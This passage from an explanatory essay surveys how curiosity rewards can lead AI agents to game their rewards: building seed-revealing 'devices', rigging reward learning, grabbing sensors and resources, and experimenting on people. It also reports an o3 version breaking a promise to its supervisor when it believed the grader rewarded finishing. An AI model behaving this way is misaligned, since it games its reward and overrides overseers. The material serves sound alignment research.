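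Schmidhuber told Fridman that someone may still find a short program behind physical events that now look random, and that this would make the universe more beautiful. If discoveries are measured in bits, the device provides this kind on demand. Unlike the delusion box, the device does not alter the AI's sensors, so a safeguard against false observations would not stop it.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits a very similar thought experiment to Steve Rayhawk, who had described it privately in 2009. Looks used it to argue against the claim that compression progress explains what people find interesting, since most people would find such a sequence and its seed very dull. Yudkowsky was concerned with what an AI with this goal would build.

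### Attempts to repair the reward

The device works only because the AI has limited computing time. Looks points out that if the measure of compression ignores running time, the stream was compressible from the start. A short program could store the beginning of the stream, try every seed until one reproduced it, and then print the rest. That program is about as short as one containing the seed, so the AI gains nothing when the seed appears. If the measure adds a logarithmic penalty for running time, an n-bit seed saves at most about log n bits, which is 8 bits for the 256-bit seed. But under both measures the AI gets credit for a search it could never finish. Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power, and Looks concludes that the problem remains for them.

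The AI might be expected to get bored, since every device works in the same way. Whether it would depends on how the designer measures progress. Schaul, Pape and colleagues, in *Coherence Progress*, separate the improvement in the compressor from the fit between a new observation and the stored ones. They start from the similarity between two pieces of data, a and b, under a compressor that does not learn:

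s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a ∪ b)

Here l is the compressed length, a is the stream and b is the seed. If the compressor can already run the generator, l(a) is 1,000,000 bits, while l(b) and l(a ∪ b) are both 256 bits, so the similarity is a million bits. The thousandth device would score as well as the first. As with the button machine, the compressor can stop improving once the AI has learned the general method of looking for a seed and running it. An AI rewarded only for that improvement could therefore lose interest in the whole class of devices, unless it had to store every new seed in its weights. Schaul and colleagues do not discuss the device, so this is an inference from their formulas.

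An AI would not necessarily value variety for its own sake, either. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy testing recipes and then make the best one forever, because its goal doesn't penalize repetition. An AI that wanted to save bits could similarly test many devices and then mass-produce the best.

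Another possible repair is to reward only discoveries that help the AI make sense of what it already knows. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider what happens when an agent adds a new object to its compressed record. If the object is noise, the agent saves no space. If it has a pattern of its own, as wallpaper does, the agent can store it compactly. They consider objects most interesting when they share structure with the record, so that one makes the other shorter to describe. A revealed seed is an almost perfect example, because its 256 bits have no pattern of their own but shorten the record by nearly a million bits. Rewarding only shared structure would favour the device over the wallpaper. Herrmann and Schmidhuber neither mention the device nor propose this filter, so this too is an inference.

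Looks suggests weighting the data instead, so that the AI gets no reward for compressing pseudo-random sequences and some reward for compressing books or pictures of faces. People seem to do something similar, since they care much more about faces and relationships than about strings of digits. But an AI could build devices that generate new pictures of faces, encrypt them and later reveal the key. MIRI's talk calls this a nearest unblocked strategy. After a programmer rules out one unwanted plan, the next best plan is often a close variant of it.

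Penalties for using resources might also discourage the AI. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes an agent whose reward is learning progress minus penalties for observation, action, computing and memory. A flat penalty per bit observed would not specifically discourage using the device, because it applies equally to science, and the device saves more per bit. A memory penalty would make a long wait for the seed less rewarding, but the AI could shorten the wait. Penalties work better if they are high for building devices and zero for observing the natural world. But an AI with access to an ordinary computer can probably write a small device in a few lines of code, so the penalty for building it may be very small.

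Limited foresight gives more protection, at least against large projects. Suppose science earns 1 unit of reward per step, while a factory for devices earns nothing during the 1,000 steps it takes to build and then yields 1,000 units per step. If a reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, the factory is worth about 4 per cent as much as science. If the loss is 0.1 per cent per step, the factory is worth about 370 times as much as science.

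A short-sighted AI could still come across a device by accident, such as an encrypted file whose password arrives later. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how an agent can predict which data will yield further progress. They prove that, under two standard assumptions about what data are likely, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the search effort since the last one. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter very little. They found a similar pattern when they ran between 34 million and 2.3 billion short programs in each of three simple computing systems. An agent that used this result to choose its data would probably stay with a device once it had found one, because the last breakthrough would always be recent. This inference goes somewhat beyond the result, which concerns a single piece of data and not a source that keeps producing more.

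### Pressure to expand

Once devices fill an AI's sensors with compressible data, it can get more reward only by recording and processing more data. Csaky argues more generally, without the devices, that if sensing, action, memory or computing power limits an agent's learning progress, the agent should relax whichever limit would most improve its future progress, if the gain justifies the resources and effort required. For example, a creature in a flat world sees only part of a circle at a time, and may be curious about what it would see if it could see the whole circle at once.

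Csaky regards this pressure as useful, and wants AI to extend people's own ability to sense, understand and act. Csaky's hypothesis, still to be tested, is that an agent will spend resources on better sensors, actuators and communication as long as they bring enough extra learning and control, and that this spending will level off once the gains no longer justify it. Csaky would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if an agent never made such investments despite clear gains, or kept making them no matter how many resources they took.

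Still, it is quite plausible as a claim about incentives. It resembles the earlier case of the agent that needs someone else's telescope, except that an AI with this reward could benefit from better equipment of almost any kind. The levelling off is only somewhat reassuring, because the penalties in Csaky's formula cover only the agent's own use of resources. An array of sensors on farmland could be disastrous for the farmers even if the AI incurred only a small penalty for it.

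Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a curiosity drive makes an AI more capable but harms alignment, the match between the AI's goals and its designers' intentions. An AI with no reason to explore may never learn enough to be useful, but a drive to learn for its own sake gives it a reason to continue when people want it to stop.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a capable AI doesn't need a curiosity drive. The AI can estimate how useful information would be and investigate when the estimate justifies the effort. It can also set aside time for questions that seem pointless, because experience shows that some of them turn out to be useful. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that an AI with an inbuilt curiosity drive might replace it with this calculation. That seems most likely if curiosity is one of several drives and interferes with the others. An AI whose only goal was compression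 progress would have no reason to give up that goal if it used the same goal to judge the change.

### People as something to learn from

If the AI can't build these devices, or its designers have ruled them out, people might be among the best things it could study. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies.

An AI that found people interesting might be just as interested in their suffering as in their happiness. Alexander imagines it letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group, or keeping people in tanks and poking them to see what happens. A reward for learning progress or information gain could well favour such treatment, because experiments can separate causes that observation alone cannot, and the reward has no term for the subjects' welfare.

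The AI might also lose interest in humans. Alexander writes that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, then gone back to much crueller experiments once they knew the result. An AI rewarded for learning progress could behave similarly, because any fixed source provides only a finite amount of learning progress. But people keep inventing games, writing books and changing their institutions, so a society could supply new material long after the AI had worked out how individuals behave.

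Simulations that need little computing power weaken this defence. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles, and then run simulations of everybody else. The simulations could be as crude as the video game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic. An AI rewarded for compression progress could still use them, because that progress can come from data about simulated people as well as real ones. They would be a poor substitute if the AI wanted the truth about real people, since they would leave out whatever it had failed to understand.

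Some of Alexander's other examples depend on different meanings of curiosity. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty it, leaving nothing to be wrong about. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might ban people from having children, because children would complicate matters. Both cases resemble surprise minimisation. An AI rewarded for learning progress would lose reward by emptying the solar system, since it would have nothing left to learn there. Alexander also imagines an AI that replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex, which fits a reward for prediction error. No single reward could produce all these outcomes, and he presents them as different things that a curious AI might turn out to want.

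The best argument that a learning-seeker would preserve life is that living things may take an extremely long time to understand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe natural phenomena such as biological systems and the weather as an almost endless source of regularities, where each discovery leads to more puzzles. An AI that planned far ahead would have a reason not to destroy something it had barely begun to understand, particularly if it could never rebuild it. This supports Musk's argument better than the comparison with Mars does.

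The same passage also makes people look replaceable, because it lists artificial objects with similar properties. These include the Mandelbrot set, a shape with detail at every scale, and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that produces complicated patterns from a few rules. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, calls for engineers to build artificial environments with this sort of endless structure. It discusses how a self-improving system should choose what to learn from, not how it would treat people. But if such environments can provide steady progress with fewer resources than a planet full of people, the AI has less incentive to preserve people.

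An AI could also preserve life as a source of information without letting people live well. Detailed scans, frozen tissue or a small captive population might preserve much of the information it wanted. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same objection to an AI that cares about truth above all else, arguing that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths. To answer this objection, a defender of Musk's plan would have to show that free people teach the AI more for the resources they use than captives, simulations or artificial worlds would.

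### From the best plan to a trained AI

Arbital gives the general form of Yudkowsky's objection. Let U be the goal that the programmer gives the AI, and V what the programmer really values. Among the options the programmer has thought of, science and art score highest on U, and they are also good by V. The AI searches a larger set of options that includes the device, and E, the expected value, compares as follows:

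E[U | device] > E[U | science and art]

E[V | device] ≪ E[V | science and art]

If the first inequality holds, science and art do not maximize the reward. The device may not maximize it either, since the AI may have a better plan that nobody has thought of. The argument leaves out training, so the inequalities cannot show that a trained AI would build the device.

During development, the AI may be unable to build devices. Arbital points out that the unwanted option may then stay hidden, because the AI gets its best available reward from the behaviour its programmers hoped for. Even years of excellent science would be weak evidence about what the AI would do with more options.

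Training also may not produce an AI that wants compression progress. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines trainers who reward an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the trainers cannot tell which one the AI has learned. Alexander would therefore rather have an AI that follows orders, whose owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

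Musk's attempt to build a truth-seeking AI ran into a related problem in 2025. xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. *If Anyone Builds It* takes this as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. The episode shows how far a system's behaviour can stray from its developer's intentions, but it isn't evidence about curiosity rewards, because the instruction was part of a text prompt.

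Yudkowsky and Soares cite a beetle experiment as evidence that optimisation can find solutions nobody wanted. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. If Anyone Builds It reports that none of the beetles learned to eat less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that especially liked eating larvae. Selection could favour these traits because they had already appeared in living beetles. Similarly, trial-and-error training can reinforce only what the agent has tried. An AI that had never encountered an encrypted stream and its key could still work out the plan by reasoning, but it would have a motive to carry it out only if training had given it a goal that the device served.

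## When training turns an incentive into behaviour

A robot with a learning-progress reward may never press the button machine's button, because training does not work out the best plan from the reward formula. Whether the robot acts on the incentive to press the button depends partly on the training method, so changing the method can lead the robot to press it even if the reward stays the same.

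### What has to hold during training

Training can turn this incentive into behaviour only if the agent's actions affect the data its predictor learns from. Suppose an agent is rewarded for picking clips from a fixed video archive that improve a predictor. It cannot add clips to the archive, so rearranging the room earns it no reward. If the clips come from the agent's own camera, moving a box changes the next clip. Designers of language models that write their own tasks sometimes filter the model's output before training on it, which reduces the model's influence on its training data.

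The training algorithm also has to credit the action that made a reward possible, even when the reward comes later. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0, the agent learns only from the reward at the current step, which makes it as short-sighted as the robot on the play mat.

Much training also runs in episodes, and the simulator resets the environment after each one. Suppose a robot can earn half a bit of reward per step by looking around, or take 50 steps to fetch a box of puzzles, earning nothing on the way, and then earn 1.5 bits per step. Ignoring discounting, fetching the box brings 15 bits in a 60-step episode, against 30 for looking around. In a 200-step episode it brings 225 bits, against 100. The reset usually restores the room but not the predictor, which retains its training on the puzzles from earlier episodes, so the box may bring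 less reward each time.

The agent also has to find the move by exploring, as in the ten-step corridor. An agent that picks among four moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of making ten particular moves in a row.

A learning-progress reward may also run out too soon to train a behaviour. Suppose the predictor's loss on a new source halves at each visit, from 8 bits to 4 to 2. The first visit earns 4 bits, the second 2, and the tenth less than 0.01. If the policy needs a few hundred rewarding visits before it goes there reliably, the reward will be almost gone long before then. Noise keeps rewarding a prediction-error agent indefinitely, so trained agents will probably seek noise more readily than they build things to learn from, even where the formulas reward both.

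### A learner that changes its own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the choice of training method can determine whether a system acts on an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's outputs change its own inputs. Their main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts which articles people click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its readership easier to predict. The second route resembles surprise minimisation, although the score is extrinsic.

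Such shifts are not always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up that behaviour at above-chance rates. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A large system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or just by chance, so the absence of the behaviour does not prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very small environments, called unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive.

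In one test, a program forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and loses points for squared error. The most accurate forecast is zero for both. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step. If that variance is large enough, the program loses fewer points overall by deliberately making a bad forecast.

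In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so only the current step's reward counts and the agent should defect.

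Basic learning algorithms nearly always passed both tests, ignoring the chance to improve their own future. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the learning itself. They used population-based training, which trains many copies at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that has been cooperating tends to enter its final step in a better position, so it scores well and the outer loop duplicates it. Each copy's own learning rule still pushes towards defection, but the agents often cooperated, which counts as a failure, when the population was large and so more likely to contain a rare cooperator. Failures were also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select.

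Population-based training revealed the incentive even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the agent's. Krueger and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so current cooperation correlates with good rewards that it did not cause. They ran two control experiments to separate this effect from longer foresight. A different outer loop, which adds up rewards over the interval, revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with no outer loop and a γ of 0. Setting γ to zero therefore does not reliably make an agent short-sighted.

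Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy has to move on, so the next learner there gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the basic algorithms. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

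The simulated recommender is closer to a real application. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to put on top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic on top always increases the user's interest in it, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders and an outer-loop step every ten time steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and moved those interests further from where they began. The mix typically collapsed into a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

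At equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more shift than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. The researchers had built shift into the simulation, so some happened under any training method, and the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased it.

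None of these systems had an intrinsic reward, but the point about outer loops probably applies to curious agents too. A designer who trains many such agents and keeps those that earn the most intrinsic reward is running an outer loop by hand. That could favour agents that have enriched their surroundings, even if each agent learns only from immediate reward. Keeping the agents with the best game scores would select for game performance instead.

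### Rigging a reward while learning it

An agent that learns its reward function as it goes, for example from human feedback, may be able to influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, but can choose the goal that is easier to score well on by asking the mother.

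Let P(R | h, ρ) be the probability that a learning process ρ gives to the reward function R after the complete history h. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R,

is the same for every policy π, from every point in the history. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

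If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the expected answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child's choice still decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse case from chess. A coin flip decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to earn the reward if the other colour wins instead. The odds for each reward function stay at 50:50, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

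Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds for expected rewards if the set of possible environments is large enough.

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because he can then earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if he asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

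They also tested whether agents learn these strategies in training. In a grid of twelve squares, an agent could walk to the money, a stethoscope or either parent, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They counted the mother's answer as correct and ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the agent knows | What it learned to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward with the remedy |
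|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent avoids learning by not asking. Until it asks, its reward function remains an even mix of the banker and doctor rewards, so the money is worth 5 points to it. Training produced these policies, although the problem is tiny and the agent can reach every useful action in a few steps.

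The counterfactual remedy is for the designer to fix a default policy, such as walking straight to the mother, and have the agent pursue whatever reward function that policy would have uncovered. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to follow whatever instruction an envelope contains in an hour. The agent can write its own instruction, but it gains nothing by doing so if it has to follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, and a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

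This applies only partly to curiosity. A learning-progress reward is a fixed formula, which counts as a single reward function over complete histories, so the agent cannot rig it. The agent can still press the button that supplies new patterns, so an uninfluenceable reward does not stop it from shaping its environment. Rigging becomes possible if people judge which discoveries are worthwhile, because the agent could then steer them towards approving easy ones.

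The counterfactual remedy is more useful. A designer could measure learning progress on data that a default policy would have collected. Building a pattern machine would then earn no reward unless its patterns helped the predictor with the default data. But the agent would also get no reward for learning about places the default policy never visits, and finding such places is a large part of curiosity's purpose.

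### Making the payments cancel

Another approach lets the agent collect intrinsic reward along the way but takes away the long-run profit. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, start from how an ideal learner would explore. They describe the agent's position by its physical situation s and the history h of everything it has seen so far. A decision problem over such pairs is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The value V is the extrinsic reward that the ideal learner can expect from there on, and it splits into two parts:

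V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history before any learning. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience has improved its prospects. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation was worth to begin with.

Curiosity rewards are rough substitutes for these values, and they mislead the agent where the two differ. Static on a television has no value because it cannot help the agent earn more later. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows down where the goal can be. Surprise minimisation treats unpredictable places as poor opportunities, which makes sense near an icy cliff but not in a safe building.

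Lidayan and colleagues propose choosing a quantity φ(h), called a potential, that measures how desirable the agent's knowledge and situation are, and paying for changes in it:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Over n steps, the discounted rewards add up to γⁿφ(hₙ) − φ(h₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows, and no policy can change the second.

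The factor γ in the formula prevents the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly learning and forgetting the same thing. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent learns something that raises φ from 0 to 1, then forgets it. The rewards are 0.9 and −1, and discounting turns the second into −0.9, so the total is zero. If the designer rewarded the plain change in φ, the rewards would be 1 and −1, with the second discounted to −0.9, and the agent would gain 0.1 from every round. An ordinary signed learning-progress reward has this small flaw whenever γ is below 1.

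Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards of this form preserve the best policy when the potential depends only on the physical situation. Lidayan and colleagues extend the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history. For a system that searches for the best learning algorithm over a range of tasks, they show that the potential-based form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best algorithm under the combined reward is also the best under the extrinsic reward alone.

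Ordinary training needs a further condition, because it adjusts a policy that acts in episodes while knowledge carries over from one episode to the next. If the agent learns something during an episode, φ is higher at the end, so the policy can still affect its reward. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if φ is bounded and never falls, then for any chosen amount ε there is a point after which φ can rise only by less than ε. After that point, the best policy under the combined reward loses less than ε of extrinsic reward. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and the combined reward may distort the agent's behaviour in the meantime.

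They tested this on Mountain Car, where a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and loses a point at every step until it reaches a flag. When they rewarded the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting that reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but did not speed up learning. When they used the greatest distance so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner. In another test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. An agent whose potential was the number of levers tried explored more and still settled on the rewarding lever. A bonus for varied choices made the agent keep switching between that lever and others.

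They also show how to convert a prediction-error reward. One potential is the error of a frozen model on the current view, and the other is the best accuracy so far of the learning model on a fixed set of recorded events. Watching static on the television cannot keep raising that accuracy, so it brings no lasting gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing the frozen model and the recorded events between training updates to prevent stagnation. But if the new recordings come from the agent's own recent experience, its changes to the world would affect the test again.

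*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method for training in episodes. The agent receives its curiosity reward as usual, and at the last step the designer subtracts all of it, with an adjustment for discounting. Intrinsic reward then totals zero in every episode, so adding it does not change which policies are best. The proof requires that the intrinsic reward at each step does not depend on later actions. Most curiosity rewards meet this condition, but empowerment does not.

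In practice, the large deduction can teach an agent that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by first subtracting the average intrinsic reward from each intrinsic reward. They tested the method on a task in which an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the strongest curiosity reward they tried, the agent trained with the adjusted method settled on a working policy after 1.26 million training steps, compared with 6.07 million for ordinary curiosity. It then took about 51 steps per episode instead of 62. Agents trained without curiosity, or with the deduction but no adjustment for the average, almost never reached the goal.

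In the setting with the weakest curiosity reward, the agent learned slightly faster with ordinary curiosity (1.46 million steps) than with the method that cancels the bonus (1.67 million). Forbes and colleagues think that in easy settings the agent may learn that the bonus always cancels before the agent has solved the task, and so stop exploring too early. The method relies on the agent being slow to connect the early bonuses with the final deduction. An agent with better foresight would presumably make that connection sooner.

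Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the intrinsic rewards at the end of each episode when the potential measures information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. Both methods also need an extrinsic reward to protect. If an agent is driven by curiosity alone, every policy gets an extrinsic reward of zero, so once the intrinsic rewards cancel, the agent has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. If changing the environment helps with the extrinsic task, the incentive to change it remains.

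### Models that learn what the grader wants

The agents discussed so far had to find a rewarded action by chance before training could reinforce it. A language model might skip this step if it could work out what earns reward and infer the action from that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about that grader. A model can also get high scores without reward-seeking, through habits that worked during training.

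To tell the two apart, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards a certain coding style, f, while users or the developer prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. They then compare how often each copy uses the style:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Putting the preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

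They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Over the run, the average gap in favour of the grader rose across 14 coding evaluations, while gaps between other authorities changed relatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, also describes a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

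This is fairly good evidence that training made this model more responsive to what it believed earned reward. It is not evidence of environment shaping, because the graders scored outside tasks and the tests did not measure whether the model would arrange for more reward later. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

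Researchers are also trying to explain why some traits spread during training and others die out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

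change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives to the attempt, w̄ is the average weight, and Δz is any change in the trait as training passes it on. The first term measures selection. Suppose a robot presses the button in 1 per cent of its attempts, and training gives those attempts twice the weight of the others. If nothing else changes, that share rises to about 2 per cent after one round. If the robot never presses the button, the covariance is zero and selection cannot favour pressing it, however large the reward would be.

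A trait that covaries with reward can also spread without contributing to it. If the most energetic explorers learn the most and also break the most furniture, training may increase breakage even though breakage adds nothing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on internal features of a language model during training on mathematics problems, and found that it accurately accounted for how they changed. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of selection, but the size and course of the change varied between features.

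Reward-seeking may spread because it works in many environments, whereas a habit such as pressing one particular button works in only a few. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate. With enough diversity, it dominates by the end of training even if it was very rare at the start. If the same holds for curiosity rewards, an agent trained in many environments would be more likely to learn a general strategy of finding or making things to learn from. The toy model makes that plausible, but it doesn't show how much diversity a real network would need.

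## Experiments on agents drawn to noise and novelty

Experiments with noise are the easiest place to look for trained agents that act on a curiosity incentive, because the prediction-error reward for watching noise never runs out. The standard test is the noisy television, a screen of unpredictable images that could in theory keep a prediction-error agent watching indefinitely. The problem dates from the first curious agents, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) still lists it as a well-known difficulty.

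Some experimenters put the noise in a fixed place, such as a wall of random pixels, where the agent can only go and look at it. Others give the agent an action that switches the noise on or changes the channel on a screen. In one experiment, the agent carries the screen with it and can watch from anywhere. An agent that keeps changing the channel shapes its environment in a small way, because it produces the unpredictable images itself instead of just going to where the noise already is.

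### A television with a remote control

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the founding experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents on prediction error alone in a wide range of environments, including 48 Atari games. They had not seen noise trap an agent in any of the games, so they built a trap on purpose.

The agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a nine-room 3D maze. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this extrinsic reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a prediction-error reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

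They tested two ways of summarising the camera image before the predictor forecasts it. One uses a frozen network with random weights. The other uses inverse-dynamics features, Pathak and colleagues' filter, which keeps whatever helps identify the agent's own actions. This filter does little to exclude a screen that the agent controls with a remote. The agent causes the channel change, so the picture on the screen is good evidence of which action it took, and training favours keeping the picture in the summary.

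With the television in the maze, both agents learned drastically more slowly, though in long runs some eventually reached the goal consistently. This suggests that the television mainly kept them from finding the goal, and that the extrinsic reward could outweigh the curiosity reward from watching it once they had found the goal. The balance presumably depends on how much weight the designer gives to curiosity. The published curves average only a few runs, so they show the slowdown clearly but give little evidence of how often agents overcome the distraction.

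### Noise that agents found for themselves

Agents have also found sources of surprise that researchers didn't intend as traps. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find goals in randomly generated 3D mazes, where one of the nine actions fired a weapon. An agent with the prediction-error reward of Pathak and colleagues learned to keep firing, which Savinov and colleagues describe as creating interesting pictures for itself.

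A clearer case comes from Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen and enters a maze, the game puts the banks in new random places. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes gameplay videos in which a curious agent constantly went in and out of the maze. The agent also kept dropping dynamite, because it could not predict when the dynamite would explode.

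The agent had no reward for scoring, but its game score rose because the banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Its coverage of the maze fell sharply at the same point in training, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues changed the reward to discount noise, the car visited more of the maze but scored poorly.

This is fairly good evidence of environment shaping. The agent kept making a change that predictably renewed its reward, and it largely stopped when the researchers changed the reward but not the game. The agent also changed the game itself, whereas in many tests with switchable noise, the action replaces the agent's next observation with a random image without changing the maze. Such an action is closer to the delusion box than to building a source of surprise.

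Sometimes the same incentive leads to skilled play. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated with each hit. Burda and colleagues' agent learned to play well without any reward for points. They suggest that it did so because complicated patterns are harder to predict and because losing its last life would restore the familiar wall. They did not test this explanation.

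Savinov and colleagues tried to prevent such habits by rewarding only views that take effort to reach. A network learns to judge whether two views lie within a certain number of steps of each other. The agent gets a bonus if its current view is farther than that from nearly every view it remembers from the episode. Changing the channel takes one step, so the new picture should bring no bonus. In mazes with very sparse rewards, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the agent that learned to fire, and with no task reward it covered at least four times as much ground. The bonus discourages quick changes to the environment, but a change that takes many steps, such as building a tower, might still count as novel.

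### Novelty bonuses and unfamiliar noise

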